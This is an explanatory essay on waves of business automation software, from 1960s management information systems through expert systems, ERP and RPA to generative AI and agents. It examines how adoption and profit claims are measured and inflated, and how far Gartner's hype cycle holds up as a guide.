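# Hype cycles in business automation software and what they show about AI adoption claims

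## The waves of automation software and the kinds of claim made for them

Business automation software does office work that employees would otherwise do by hand, such as recording orders, paying bills and compiling reports. Companies have bought it in waves since the 1960s. A wave is a period of heavy selling and buying of one kind of software, plus its aftermath. Gartner, a firm that sells assessments of technology markets to buyers, has since 1995 drawn this pattern as a "hype cycle", in which interest climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment" and slowly recovers. The current wave is artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the public argument about it rests on adoption claims, statements that some share of firms, workers or tasks uses or gains from a technology.

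A current example is the claim that 89% of organisations use AI, up from 88% a year earlier. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consulting firm McKinsey, bases the figure on a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries. It is the share who said their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one business function, so a manufacturer counts even if it only uses a chatbot to draft advertisements. McKinsey has also changed the question over the years. In 2017 it counted companies that used AI in a core part of their business or at scale, in 2018 and 2019 those that had built at least one AI capability into their processes or products, and from 2020 those that had adopted AI in one function. The "regular use" wording dates from 2025.

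Other figures from the same questionnaire are much smaller. Among organisations that use AI, 22% are experimenting, 34% are running pilots (small trials, often on chosen cases and with the vendor's help) and 44%, or about 39% of all respondents, are at least scaling it across the enterprise. About 37% attribute any of their operating profit to AI, and about 6% credit it with at least 5% of profit and describe its value as significant. A writer could accurately quote 89%, 39%, 37% or 6% from this survey.

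### Seven kinds of software and one invoice

The differences between the kinds of software are easiest to see on a single job, such as paying suppliers, which almost every company has to do. *Reengineering Work* (Hammer, 1990) describes how Ford's North American accounts payable department, with more than 500 staff, did it in the early 1980s. The purchasing department sent a copy of each order, the receiving dock sent a record of what had arrived, and the supplier sent an invoice. A clerk compared 14 data items across the three documents and paid if they agreed. The department spent most of its time on cases where they disagreed.

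A management information system (MIS) was meant to be a single computer system that kept every manager in a company informed. The historian Thomas Haigh traces the phrase's public debut to a 1959 conference. Enthusiasts drew the system as a pyramid, with routine jobs such as invoicing at the bottom, reports for day-to-day control in the middle, and models that executives could use to ask "what if?" at the top. For invoices, the computer would record each bill and use the same figures in a report on what the company owed, but a clerk still had to deal with any bill that didn't match its order.

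An expert system applies hand-written if-then rules taken from human specialists. One for invoices might have the rule "if the price is within 2% of the order and the supplier is on the approved list, pay". It can settle some of the discrepancies that an MIS would only report, but somebody has to foresee each situation and write a rule for it. This example is mostly hypothetical, as O'Leary found few commercial applications in the field in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Accounting*. Ownby described a related system in actual use at the snack maker Frito-Lay in *Modeling Complex Business Logic In The Development Of Enterprise Solutions*. From 1990 it searched transactions for inventory errors and proposed corrections, and its users came to include 60 accounting clerks.

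Enterprise resource planning (ERP) is a single software suite and database meant to run a company's finance, orders, stock and staff records. Ford's remedy for its invoice problem used the same principle on a smaller scale. Purchasing entered each order in a shared database, the dock clerk checked deliveries against it, and the computer matched three items and prepared the cheque. Ford asked suppliers to stop sending invoices. An ERP suite provides a similar shared record ready-made, but it depends on every department entering its data in the same way. A classic ERP suite also can't interpret a letter from a supplier.

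In robotic process automation (RPA), a software "robot" logs in and works through application screens as a clerk would, following fixed rules. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) describes robots at a British mobile operator, each a software licence with its own login and password. An invoice robot would copy the supplier, number and amount from a spreadsheet into the ERP screens, without any change to the ERP system. RPA's weakness is that robots follow their rules literally. A robot treats "St. Louis" and "Saint Louis" as different places unless it has a rule that matches them. When excited O2 customers ordered the same new iPhone several times, the robot shipped them several phones. An invoice robot with no rule about duplicates would pay a bill twice.

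Machine learning software learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. Trained on thousands of past invoices with the totals marked, it can find the total on an invoice with a new layout. It can also flag a bill that looks like a duplicate. The company needs enough past examples to train it and, because its answers are estimates, a clerk to handle the doubtful cases.

Generative AI means machine-learning models that produce text, code or images on request. A clerk can give such a model an invoice and an order, ask why they don't match, and get an explanation and a draft email to the supplier. No one has to write rules or collect training examples first. The clerk still has to fetch the documents, check the answer (a fluent explanation can contain a wrong figure) and enter the payment.

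An AI agent is a generative AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using other software as it goes. With access to the mailbox, the ERP system and the warehouse records, an agent can pick up an invoice for 100 units, find that only 90 arrived, write to the supplier for a credit note, post the corrected amount and refer anything above a set limit to a person. Agents in late 2026 can do this kind of work. Whether a company can use them for it depends on the limits it sets on what the agent may pay and on its data integration, which means finding, cleaning, matching and connecting data and systems so that a tool can use them.

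### The waves from the 1960s to 2026

The dates below are rough. They mark when selling was heaviest, which is often years after the invention, and the waves overlap.

| Period | What vendors sold | What they promised | Who did the selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Management information systems | Complete, timely information for every manager from one firm-wide system | Computer makers (IBM, RCA, General Electric, Univac), consultancies, business academics, companies' own systems staff |
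| 1980s | Expert systems | A specialist's judgement in a program that less experienced staff could use | Specialist AI firms such as Teknowledge |
| 1990s | ERP | One suite and one database in place of separate departmental systems | SAP and its rivals, with Accenture and Deloitte installing |
| 2010s | RPA | Clerical work at much lower cost, with existing systems left alone | Blue Prism and its rivals, outsourcing firms, advisers |
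| Mid-2010s onward | Machine learning | Predictions and decisions drawn from a company's own records | Cloud-computing companies, analytics vendors, consultancies |
| 2023 onward | Generative AI | Faster writing, searching and coding for every office worker | Model developers such as OpenAI, Microsoft, consultancies |
| 2025 onward | AI agents | Whole tasks finished with little supervision | Model developers, business-software vendors, consultancies |

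Claims for automation software have often extended beyond clerical work to judgement. In the 1960s, according to *The Totally Integrated Management Information System in 1960s Sweden*, computer specialists saw automated decision-making as the logical next step after automated clerical routines. David Cheriton, a Stanford professor and technology investor, recalled in Computer Weekly's *Hype vs reality* that in the late 1980s "expert systems were going to take over the universe". The 1980s AI bubble was government-funded, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

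A single date per wave also hides the order of events within it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Manager's Guide to IT Innovation Waves* separates the attention a technology gets from its adoption (a commitment to install it), its implementation and the value companies eventually draw from it. Attention and adoption peak at roughly the same time, implementation peaks later, and value later still, often long after conferences and journalists have turned to other topics. An observer at the height of the excitement will therefore find plenty of adoption and almost no value, whether or not the technology later proves valuable.

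### From purchase to profit

Six rungs lie between a contract and a better profit. Imagine a company with 40 invoice clerks and a new AI tool:

1. Bought: the company pays for 40 licences.
2. Tried: six clerks run a pilot for two months on tidy invoices from ten large suppliers, with the vendor's engineer at hand.
3. In production: the tool handles real invoices every day, and a named person is responsible for keeping it running.
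4. Used by most intended staff: 30 of the 40 clerks do their work with it.
5. Realised saving: the tool frees a fifth of the clerks' time, equal to eight full-time jobs. The company leaves three vacancies unfilled, and the rest of the freed time drains into other tasks without raising output. Its realised saving, the part that shows up as lower cost or more output, is three salaries.
6. Effect on profit: three salaries, less everything the tool costs.

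The last two rungs can give very different figures for return on investment (ROI), which is benefits minus costs, divided by costs. Suppose a clerk costs $40,000 a year and the tool costs $100,000. Counting eight jobs' worth of freed time as the benefit gives an ROI of 220%, while counting three unfilled vacancies gives 20%.

A claim of one kind is weak evidence for a stronger one. For example, paid seats are the usual measure of how much software has been bought, but they don't show how much it is used. In July, Law (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats*, reported 30 million seats for Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. Six months earlier, when the count was 15 million, Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*, compared it with 450 million commercial subscribers to Microsoft's office suite. If that base has stayed about the same,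 30 million is roughly 7% of it. The seat count is good evidence that employers are paying, but it doesn't show how many employees open the assistant. It also leaves out subscribers who use the separate Copilot Chat, so it could overstate or understate use.

Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, notes that payment data can miss companies' use of free tools and include subscriptions that staff rarely use. One team may also run AI in production while most of the company has changed nothing. The rungs therefore rank kinds of evidence more than they describe a fixed sequence, and staff sometimes start using a tool before anyone has bought it.

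Long before generative AI, Fichman and Kemerer (1999) compared when firms acquired three kinds of programming technology with when they deployed them. In *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, they called the difference an "assimilation gap". They found a very pronounced gap for computer-aided software engineering tools, which help programmers design and write software, and more moderate gaps for relational databases and fourth-generation programming languages. They warned against concluding from sales data that a technology will inevitably be widely used.

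Vendors' headlines tend to merge rungs. The software company Creatio surveyed more than 600 IT and business decision-makers for *The State of Enterprise AI Adoption* and announced that 70% of organizations are "running AI and not testing it". The 70% combines three answers: 31% had deployed AI in selected functions, 25% were scaling it and 14% had embedded it across the organisation. If the respondents are right, all three groups are using AI in production, so the headline is fair. But only the 14% comes near the rung where most intended staff use the tool, and none of the three answers concerns savings.

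Sceptics make the same mistake in the opposite direction when they take the fact that only 37% of McKinsey's respondents see any effect on company profit to mean that AI did nothing for the other 63%. Tinkoff and colleagues report that even people who saw no company-wide effect described financial gains in particular functions, most often lower costs in areas such as supply chains and customer service. Eight in ten respondents who use AI in their own jobs said it had made them more productive. These are self-reports, and a worker who feels faster hasn't necessarily saved the employer money, but they are evidence about effects that company profit doesn't measure.

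### Who has a stake in the figures

Software vendors have the most obvious interest in these claims, and it affects which kinds they make. Haigh notes that one of the great attractions of the MIS for 1960s computer salesmen was that its benefits would appear in the overall performance of management, where nobody could measure them. RPA vendors instead led with financial returns. Lacity and colleagues reported a three-year ROI of 650 to 800% at Telefónica O2. Blue Prism, whose software Telefónica O2 ran, was the launch sponsor of their research.

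Consultancies earn fees by installing the software and redesigning work around it, and Hammer ran one. According to the magazine strategy+business, researchers at the consulting firm Index were collecting anecdotes like his Ford story, which became the foundation of a new line of consulting that Hammer named "reengineering".

Analyst firms such as Gartner and Forrester sell advice to technology buyers, and they also help create the software categories those buyers choose from. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, three Gartner analysts identified ERP as a new class of software in early 1990, several years before SAP's R/3 product came to exemplify it. One of Gartner's ERP experts later said, "We drove the market". In 1998 the founder of a small company called Niku pitched his project-management program to several analyst firms, and an analyst at Aberdeen Group responded with a white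 paper announcing a new market called "professional services automation". Analysts gain a reputation when a category they named takes off.

Investors profit when others believe the claims made for a technology. In Software Memories' *Historical notes on artificial intelligence* (2015), a former analyst regrets having earned investment-banking fees by encouraging people to make money-losing investments in 1980s AI vendors. But a person's financial stake doesn't determine their view. Cheriton, who warned of over-promising, and Benaich, who compared adoption figures carefully, are both technology investors.

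Executives at the companies that buy automation software also make claims for it. In the 1960s, companies including Pillsbury and Lockheed published proud accounts of unfinished MIS projects, which put pressure on competitors to announce their own. At such firms the "systems men", staff specialists in office procedures, hoped that a firm-wide system would get them out of the accounting department and win them the president's confidence. Executives also answer surveys about AI use. Of the roughly 1,500 people who told McKinsey in 2026 about their own use of AI, 72% were executives or senior managers, the people most likely to have approved the spending.

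Reports that automation is failing can also help sell services. Haigh describes a genre of 1960s articles that opened with the well-known failure of computers to fulfil their potential and then recommended a cure, usually one in the author's own area of expertise. McKinsey consultants published the most cited of the gloomy findings in 1963, reporting that two-thirds of large companies were failing to get savings from their computers. They recommended more involvement from top management and more ambitious uses. In 2026 the McKinsey survey found that the share of companies with any profit from AI was flat at 37%, and McKinsey attributed the success of the best performers partly to committed senior leaders and redesigned workflows. The advice may well be sound both times, but McKinsey also sells help in following it.

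## What became of computer systems, expert systems and ERP

In 1963, McKinsey's consultants reported that two-thirds of large companies were failing to get savings from their computers. Five years later, they were more positive about clerical work. *Unlocking the Computer's Profit Potential* (1968), which the magazine Computers and Automation (1969) reprinted, said that "as a super-clerk" the computer had "more than paid its way". Of the 36 companies studied, 30 had moved all or nearly all of their routine administration and accounting onto computers. The consultants were worried about the projects that came next, because spending kept rising and the newer uses showed less and less profit.

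It is hard to say how much had improved since 1963, because McKinsey studied 27 companies the first time and 36 the second, and was selling advice both times. Tom Alexander of Fortune, whom Haigh quotes, wrote at about the same time that computers had rarely cut costs "even in routine clerical work". Still, many companies in the 1963 study were probably early in their clerical projects, and writers went on citing its figure for years as a verdict on business computing.

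### Management information systems

The computer industry's revenue grew from $600 million in 1960 to $7 billion in 1968, according to History of Computer Communications. A typical company in McKinsey's study spent $187 on staff for every $100 it spent on hardware: $86 to run the computers, $43 to keep existing programs up to date and $58 to develop new ones. New development took about a fifth of the computer budget, and McKinsey's consultants thought a company's long-run results depended on how well it chose those projects.

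Many companies chose computer projects casually. At one, three proposals from 1967 would have taken 80% of the development staff's time. One was a "strategic management information system", which its sponsoring manager described as basic research. Nobody had worked out what information the executives needed or what it would cost to supply. McKinsey's consultants recommended three tests for such proposals: whether the technology can do the job, whether the benefits will exceed the costs, and whether managers will adapt to the system. Companies tended to apply only the technical test at the outset, and often learned whether managers would use a system only after paying for it.

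The president of a German chemical company was more careful. By 1967 it was technically feasible to give him a desk-side screen that could call up any figure in the company's files, but he turned it down, telling McKinsey's interviewer, "I already get all the routine data I can handle." Russell Ackoff, a management scientist, made this objection more generally the same year in *Management Misinformation Systems*. Designers assumed that managers mostly suffer from a lack of relevant information, need the information they ask for, and will make better decisions once they have it. Ackoff argued that these assumptions were unjustified in many, if not most, cases.

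Some of the newer projects paid well. One maker of construction equipment used computers to combine sales forecasts from 31 countries, plan production at 13 plants and track about 2,000 engineering changes a month. Its losses on obsolete parts fell from as much as $1.5 million a year to about $500,000. Management also credited the computers with a 2% cut in direct labour, worth $2 million a year, or 5% of pre-tax profit. These are the company's own estimates, and it had been building the systems for 12 years.

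The most profitable cases in McKinsey's study of computer use had started with an operating manager's problem, such as running out of factory capacity in Italy while laying off skilled workers in Brazil. The consultants guessed that computer staff working alone had drawn up more than half of the proposals then awaiting approval. The study can't show what share of companies lost money on computers, because it defined the "more successful" users as the top half of its sample.

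The grandest promise of the period was a single management information system (MIS) that would inform every manager. Haigh found no record of any major company completing a fully integrated MIS in the 1960s or even the 1970s. All 33 manufacturers surveyed by the consulting firm Booz, Allen and Hamilton in 1966 said they were working on objectives for an eventual total system, but none treated linking its existing programs as an immediate goal. RCA, which sold computers, applied the MIS label to a system that tracked spare parts and periodically issued accounting reports. Because an MIS would eventually include everything, a company could call almost any program its first phase. A survey could therefore have put MIS adoption at 100% or at zero, depending on whether it counted systems that companies had started or only those they had completed.

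Builders planned to ask each manager, from the president down, what he needed to know. But managers were bad at explaining this, and their answers would have gone out of date during the years of construction. Programs shared files, so a small change to one program's data format could stop the others from working. The computers of the 1960s were also far too weak for the job. Enthusiasts had tended to dismiss this problem, insisting that poor management and unimaginative use held companies back more than the machines did.

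John Dearden, a Harvard expert on financial controls, had a more basic objection. He had criticised the idea since the mid-1960s and published "MIS Is a Mirage" in 1972. As Haigh summarises his case, the various kinds of management information have too little in common for one group of specialists to design them all. Dearden accepted that computers helped with logistics, where production, ordering and distribution have to fit together, but he thought a company with poor financial controls needed better managers. In 1968 the McKinsey consultant Ridley Rhind had endorsed much of this, writing that data from daily operations were of very little interest to top management, even in summary.

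Companies kept buying computers throughout this disappointment. In 1968 Richard Canning, who published a respected computing newsletter, judged that the best systems in use were limited but gave top managers valuable scheduled reports. In the 1970s the idea of a total system gave way to the database, a store of records that many programs could share. "MIS" stayed in use as an ordinary name for the computer department.

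### Expert systems

The expert systems of the 1980s had the narrower aim of automating one kind of specialist judgement at a time. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who did most to promote them, argued that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional. In his column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes how people built them. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed experts, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, they traced the chain of rules that had led to it and asked the expert what to change.

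The program holds a list of facts and a set of rules, each with a condition and an action. When the facts meet a rule's condition, the rule "fires": the program carries out the action, which changes the facts and may allow other rules to fire. Suppose a customer orders a processor, a disk drive and a cabinet with two slots. The program has four rules, and at each step it fires the first one that applies:

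1. If the order has a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
2. If a part has no slot and a cabinet has a free one, put the part there.
3. If a part has no slot and no cabinet has a free one, add a two-slot cabinet.
4. If every part has a slot, print the layout and stop.

Rule 1 fires first and adds a controller. Rule 2 then fires twice, putting the processor and the disk drive in the cabinet, which fills it. The controller doesn't fit, so rule 3 adds a second cabinet, rule 2 puts the controller in it, and rule 4 prints the layout. The program added the second cabinet by chaining the rules, none of which links disk drives to extra cabinets.

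Chaining also spreads mistakes. If the manufacturer brings out a disk drive with a built-in controller and nobody rewrites rule 1, the program will add a controller the customer doesn't need, and then perhaps a cabinet to hold it.

Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, used this method on a much larger scale. A typical order for one of its VAX computers involved about 90 components. The technical editors who checked each order for missing or incompatible parts and wrote assembly instructions had become a bottleneck. Several attempts to automate their work with conventional programs had failed. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University proposed an expert system. Digital wouldn't pay for it at first, so he offered to build a simple prototype within a few months. The first release of the program, later called XCON, had 480 configuration rules.

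By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98%, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a Middlesex University lecture note. If that accuracy refers to whole orders, between 1,600 and 4,000 of them contained errors. The same note gives savings of $25 million a year. Haigh reports that Digital claimed more than $40 million a year, but for XCON and a related system together. Neither figure comes with a cost breakdown that would let an outsider check it. Digital's success with XCON nevertheless became the standard evidence for expert systems in general. Textbooks and magazines repeated the story constantly, usually adding that the program had shortened delivery times by months.

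The rules needed far more upkeep than Feigenbaum's "few hundred" would suggest. Soloway and colleagues (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to alter, so Digital created a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it. By 1989, Haigh notes, Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems.

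Digital could probably afford them. If each of the 59 cost $100,000 a year, the bill was about $6 million, well below either estimate of the savings. But Digital was unusual in having tens of thousands of complicated orders to spread that cost over. A company with a few hundred difficult decisions a year would have needed much of the same expertise for a small fraction of the benefit. Companies had bought expert systems to reduce their dependence on experts, but then had to hire new experts to maintain them. According to Haigh, most companies struggled to build the skills they needed to use the software, and a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages.

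Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, cites typical estimates of about $1 billion invested in the boom in 1985 alone. Governments added more, partly because Feigenbaum had persuaded many Americans that Japan's research programme threatened the US computer industry. Startups sold "shells", expert-system programs to which customers had to add their own rules. But customers wanted programs that already contained the relevant knowledge, because gathering it was the major cost. Other firms sold expensive workstations designed for AI software, until cheaper general-purpose machines overtook them.

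At a 1984 conference, Drew McDermott, a Yale professor (and not the McDermott who built XCON), described a worst case in which the startups fail, large companies lose interest and researchers rename their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". He said some people called this an "AI winter". Something very similar had happened by the end of the decade.

The best evidence on individual systems comes from Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*. Gill traced by telephone an important subset of the commercial expert systems listed in a catalogue compiled in 1987. Between 1987 and 1992, most fell into disuse or their owners abandoned them. About a third were still thriving. Forecasters had put the market for expert systems at $4 billion, but it turned out to be about a tenth of that size.

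Gill's explanation matters more than the survival rate. He found that many of these systems were short-lived because the intended users never accepted them, their developers left, nobody managed the handover from development to maintenance, or the company's priorities changed, rather than because of technical or economic failure. Company staff told him this by telephone, sometimes years afterwards, and they may have preferred blaming a reorganisation to admitting that a project had been a bad idea. The one-third figure also has no comparison group. Some conventional programs from 1987 must have disappeared by 1992 too, and a catalogue is likely to have favoured systems that their owners were proud of.

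Rule-based software outlived the market for expert systems. Senator points out that Oracle and other database companies added rule processing to their products, where it could work directly on a company's records. He thinks the emphasis on stand-alone systems was a dead end. Several employees may handle an airline booking over several days, for example, so a program that helps with it has to work closely with the database that holds it. Robotic process automation later brought fixed rules back as a separate product.

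Haigh compares expert systems with the relational database, a technology of the same period that stores records in linked tables. It too began as a bold idea that many people doubted, and startups with close ties to universities sold it. Oracle, which sold relational databases, became one of the world's most successful businesses. In the early 1980s, a buyer who looked at the researchers' credentials and the excitement around each technology would have had trouble telling which would last.

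### ERP

With ERP, companies in the 1990s built something like the integrated system that MIS enthusiasts had described, and Haigh treats it as a direct continuation of their plans. Dearden had expected areas such as finance and marketing to need their own systems, so he was partly wrong. But ERP mainly records and coordinates transactions, which is close to what he thought computers would be useful for. It didn't fulfil the 1960s hope of automating executives' decisions.

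ERP buyers usually spent most of their money on consultants, moving old records into the new database, training, and changing how departments worked, rather than on the software licence. In 1998 Thomas Davenport explained in the Harvard Business Review why the last of these costs was so large. An ERP suite has built-in assumptions about how a company takes orders, sets prices and closes its books. The buyer can adjust some settings, but beyond that it must either change its practices or pay for modifications that make the software harder to maintain. A company with muddled procedures might gain from adopting standard ones, while a company that competed by doing something unusual could lose its advantage.

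Hershey, the American chocolate maker, became the best-known example of an ERP installation going wrong. In July 1999 it switched on an ERP suite from SAP and new software for customer orders and logistics, just as shops were placing their Halloween orders. For weeks it couldn't deliver sweets sitting in its warehouses, and its sales and profit fell that quarter. Hershey kept the software, however, and upgraded it in 2002 without a similar disruption. A survey of ERP projects would therefore have counted Hershey as a disaster in late 1999 but as a user three years later.

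Two studies examined whether companies gained from ERP on average. Hitt, Wu and Zhou (2002) compared companies that had bought ERP with those that hadn't. The buyers did better on a wide range of financial measures, and investors valued them more highly, although their performance and productivity slowed for a time shortly after installation. Hendricks, Singhal and Stratman (2007) studied companies that had announced ERP installations and found some evidence of higher profitability, mostly among early adopters, but no improvement in shareholder returns. They also found no lasting harm, despite the high cost of installation.

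These results support a modest claim for ERP. Well-run companies may have been more likely to buy it, so good management could explain some of the difference in performance. Such comparisons could also miss companies that went bankrupt or cancelled a project before announcing it. ERP may have been useful even though shareholders saw no extra returns, because investors may already have expected the gains and competition may have passed some of them on to customers. The slowdown that Hitt, Wu and Zhou found is also relevant to the productivity paradox, the puzzle of why heavy computer spending was slow to show up in productivity statistics.

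### Abandoned, absorbed or profitable after years

Clerical computing paid off within a few years at most of the large companies McKinsey studied, if its consultants were right. These companies already had orderly manual procedures and could measure what they saved in salaries. The total MIS failed as a project, but much of it reappeared as ERP some 25 years later, when companies had more powerful computers and could buy ready-made software. Most of the expert systems Gill traced fell out of use, and database companies absorbed the technique. ERP was expensive and sometimes disastrous to install, but it benefited many of the companies that kept it.

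Vendors exaggerated in every case, so exaggeration alone is a poor guide to which of these outcomes a technology will have. Whether a verdict is right also depends heavily on when it is made. Dearden was right in 1972 that nobody could build an integrated system for a whole company, but it would have been wrong to conclude that nobody ever would.

Expert systems are most comparable to present AI in the reasons companies stopped using them. Staff can reject an AI agent that works, just as they rejected working expert systems. A company can lose the two people who understood how the agent was set up, or a new chief executive can cancel the project. Better models don't prevent any of this. Senator also observes that expert systems often dealt with only a small part of a professional's job. Diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's day, so a program that diagnosed perfectly would have saved doctors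 little time. An AI tool that speeds up one step of a long process has the same limitation, though an agent that can complete several steps is less limited.

Expert systems are a poor comparison for general AI models because the companies using them had to write the knowledge in as rules. Digital needed 6,200 rules to configure computers, and every new product required more. Those rules would have been no help to a bank, and they improved only when somebody rewrote them. A general AI model learns from a huge body of text before any customer buys it, and the same model can read an invoice, summarise a contract or write a program. When its developer releases a better version, customers get the improvement without interviewing experts or writing rules.

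General models also cope better with unexpected cases. An expert system was unreliable at the edge of what its builders had foreseen, while a general model can often reason through a case that nobody described to it, though it may do so wrongly. Mistakes were easier to correct in an expert system, because a knowledge engineer could find the rule behind them and change it. Senator points out that the knowledge in a large model is spread across so many numerical weights that people find it difficult, if not impossible, to examine. A company that uses a general model still has maintenance to do, but the work shifts from writing rules to checking results, updating permissions and retesting the system whenever the model changes.

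Senator describes three ways the current AI boom could end. In "disillusionment", investment collapses, as it did for expert systems. In "realism", companies settle on the uses that work and treat AI as one component of larger systems. In "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did after the excesses of the late 1990s. He considers this outcome possible for AI.

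Gill's one-third survival rate is a poor forecast for AI projects. Some of the systems he traced fell out of use because the people who could maintain their rules had left, whereas a company that rents a general model relies on the developer for most of that work. Companies still have to manage user acceptance, handovers and changing priorities, so those parts of his finding apply to AI with little change.

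## How enthusiasm spreads among buyers

In the early 1980s, managers could not easily tell that relational databases would last but the market for expert systems would not. Managers choosing AI tools face a similar difficulty. They hear about a technology from vendors, consultants, journalists and other companies long before they can test it on their own work, so other people's enthusiasm strongly influences their choices. Gartner's hype cycle is the best-known model of how that enthusiasm rises and falls.

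### The Gartner curve

The Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn published the hype cycle curve in 1995. Gerard, a system administrator and critic of cryptocurrency, traces it to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who had observed that publicity for a new technology peaks well before the technology is useful to a company's computer department. Fosdick had no measurements behind his graph. He wanted to help computer departments spot the technologies that would become useful, and he didn't assume that all of them would. Fenn's later description, which Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022) quotes, is more optimistic. In it, mass adoption follows "a backlash until somebody gets it right, often Apple".

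Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, set out what should be happening at each of the five stages:

1. Technology trigger: a breakthrough, demonstration or press release attracts attention. Usually only laboratory prototypes exist.
2. Peak of inflated expectations: small vendors crowd in to profit from the publicity. Many companies look at the technology, but most don't act yet.
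3. Trough of disillusionment: some early trials fail publicly, the press loses interest, and vendors close or merge. The survivors improve their products.
4. Slope of enlightenment: a wider range of companies learns where the technology works. At the start of this stage, often far fewer than 5% of potential buyers have adopted it.
5. Plateau of productivity: mainstream companies buy. This typically begins when about 30% of the intended users have adopted the technology.

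In the 2003 version, the vertical axis is "visibility" and the horizontal axis is "maturity". The page for Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, 2024* (2024) describes the vertical axis as expectations and the horizontal axis as an innovation's proven value over time. Neither axis has units. Linden and Fenn explain that each technology has its own vertical scale, so a specialised network technology at its peak may still get less attention than a consumer product far from its own. They attribute the first rise to media speculation and the second to better performance and growing adoption. The height of the curve therefore reflects press excitement on the left and something closer to real use on the right, so no single measurement could trace the whole line.

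Gartner's analysts place each technology by consensus. Linden and Fenn write that early placements depend mostly on the amount of hype, and that evidence about performance and adoption matters more later. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'* lists some of the inputs, including stock market activity, media citations and enquiries from Gartner's clients. One technology can occupy different positions on different charts. In 2003 speech recognition might be on the slope for call centres and in the trough for desktop computers. This is reasonable because software can be ready for one job and not for another, but it also makes a wrong placement hard to prove.

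The timing of the hype cycle is just as loose. Linden and Fenn gave five to eight years for a normal technology and one or two decades for a slow one. Gartner now says the cycle often takes three to five years, while its analyst Mark Raskino told The Irish Times that cycles can last from 10 to 30 years. Because the range is so wide, the owner of a disappointing product can nearly always say it's still on schedule.

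### How well technologies fit it

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's technology databases for evidence that technologies pass through a peak, a disappointment and a recovery. They found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports, but still suggested that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of how technologies develop, without necessarily keeping Gartner's curve.

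Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reached a similar view in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), after reviewing two decades of the charts. His firm, Icon Ventures, said the predictions had held up "not that well." According to *Worth Reading* (2020), a short digest of his findings, many technologies died, and some major ones were becoming mainstream before anybody noticed. Gerard cites smartphones, which appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006 without having appeared at the peak.

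The Economist estimated in August 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence from excitement to despondency to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. These estimates depend on what counts as a recovery. For example, rule processing survived inside Oracle's databases after the market for expert systems collapsed, which one researcher might count as a failure and another as a success. Even so, the estimates suggest that most technologies in the trough stay there, whereas the hype cycle curve shows recovery as certain.

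These counts are difficult because entries on the charts come and go. BigDATAwire listed eight AI-related technologies, including generative AI, that were on Gartner's 2024 chart of emerging technologies but not on the 2025 one. Other entries move backwards. THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) reported that cloud AI services, meaning AI that customers rent over the internet, had fallen from the slope of enlightenment to the bottom of the trough in a year. Gartner attributed the fall to the many generative AI services that had come to market and to customers' trouble with their capacity, reliability and cost. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means that the label covered a different set of products from the year before, so the chart wasn't following one technology.

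### Why sellers like a curve that recovers

Gartner's hype cycle chart shows only one path out of the trough, and it leads upwards. Two products that have both just failed in a series of well-publicised trials sit at the same point at the bottom of the trough, even if one will be in most large companies in ten years and the other will have disappeared. The vendor of either product can show the chart to a hesitant customer and present the failures as a stage on the way to success.

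Gerard saw Bitcoin and blockchain advocates invoke the hype curve for years. He points out that the trough is a particularly bad time to do so, because nobody then has evidence that the technology will recover. Mullany thinks people accept the argument partly because they are surrounded by the technologies that succeeded and have forgotten the others. In his view, "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle".

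Gartner can reply that it offers a guide to timing, not a law. Linden and Fenn advise companies against buying a technology because it is fashionable or dismissing it because early results disappoint. They recommend other methods for ranking a company's own projects. They also describe technologies that never reach the plateau: some lose to a competitor, "ghosts" work but attract too few buyers, and others, such as expert systems, shrink to a niche. Gerard is a little unfair to present Gartner's 2018 statement that some innovations fail as a late admission, since Gartner had published much the same thing 15 years earlier.

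The reply accurately describes what Gartner has written, but it doesn't make the curve useful for forecasting. A buyer deciding when to invest must first know whether the technology will recover, and the curve can't be used to predict that. Linden and Fenn also wrote that the curve leads people to expect most technologies to go through overenthusiasm and disillusionment "inevitably". Vendors can put the curve on a slide without the pages of exceptions. The best-supported part of the pattern is Fosdick's original observation that publicity usually comes long before widespread use.

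### Generative AI and agents on the 2026 charts

Generative AI first appeared on Gartner's emerging technologies chart in 2020, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). On Gartner's separate AI chart, it was at the top in 2023 and close to the edge of the trough a year later. Today's General Counsel's *Gartner's AI Hype Cycle* (2025) reported that it had begun its descent in 2025. Gartner (2026) didn't give generative AI a new position when it announced this year's AI chart on October 1, but said that concerns had shifted from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and pay for themselves. Such concerns are typical of a technology in the trough.

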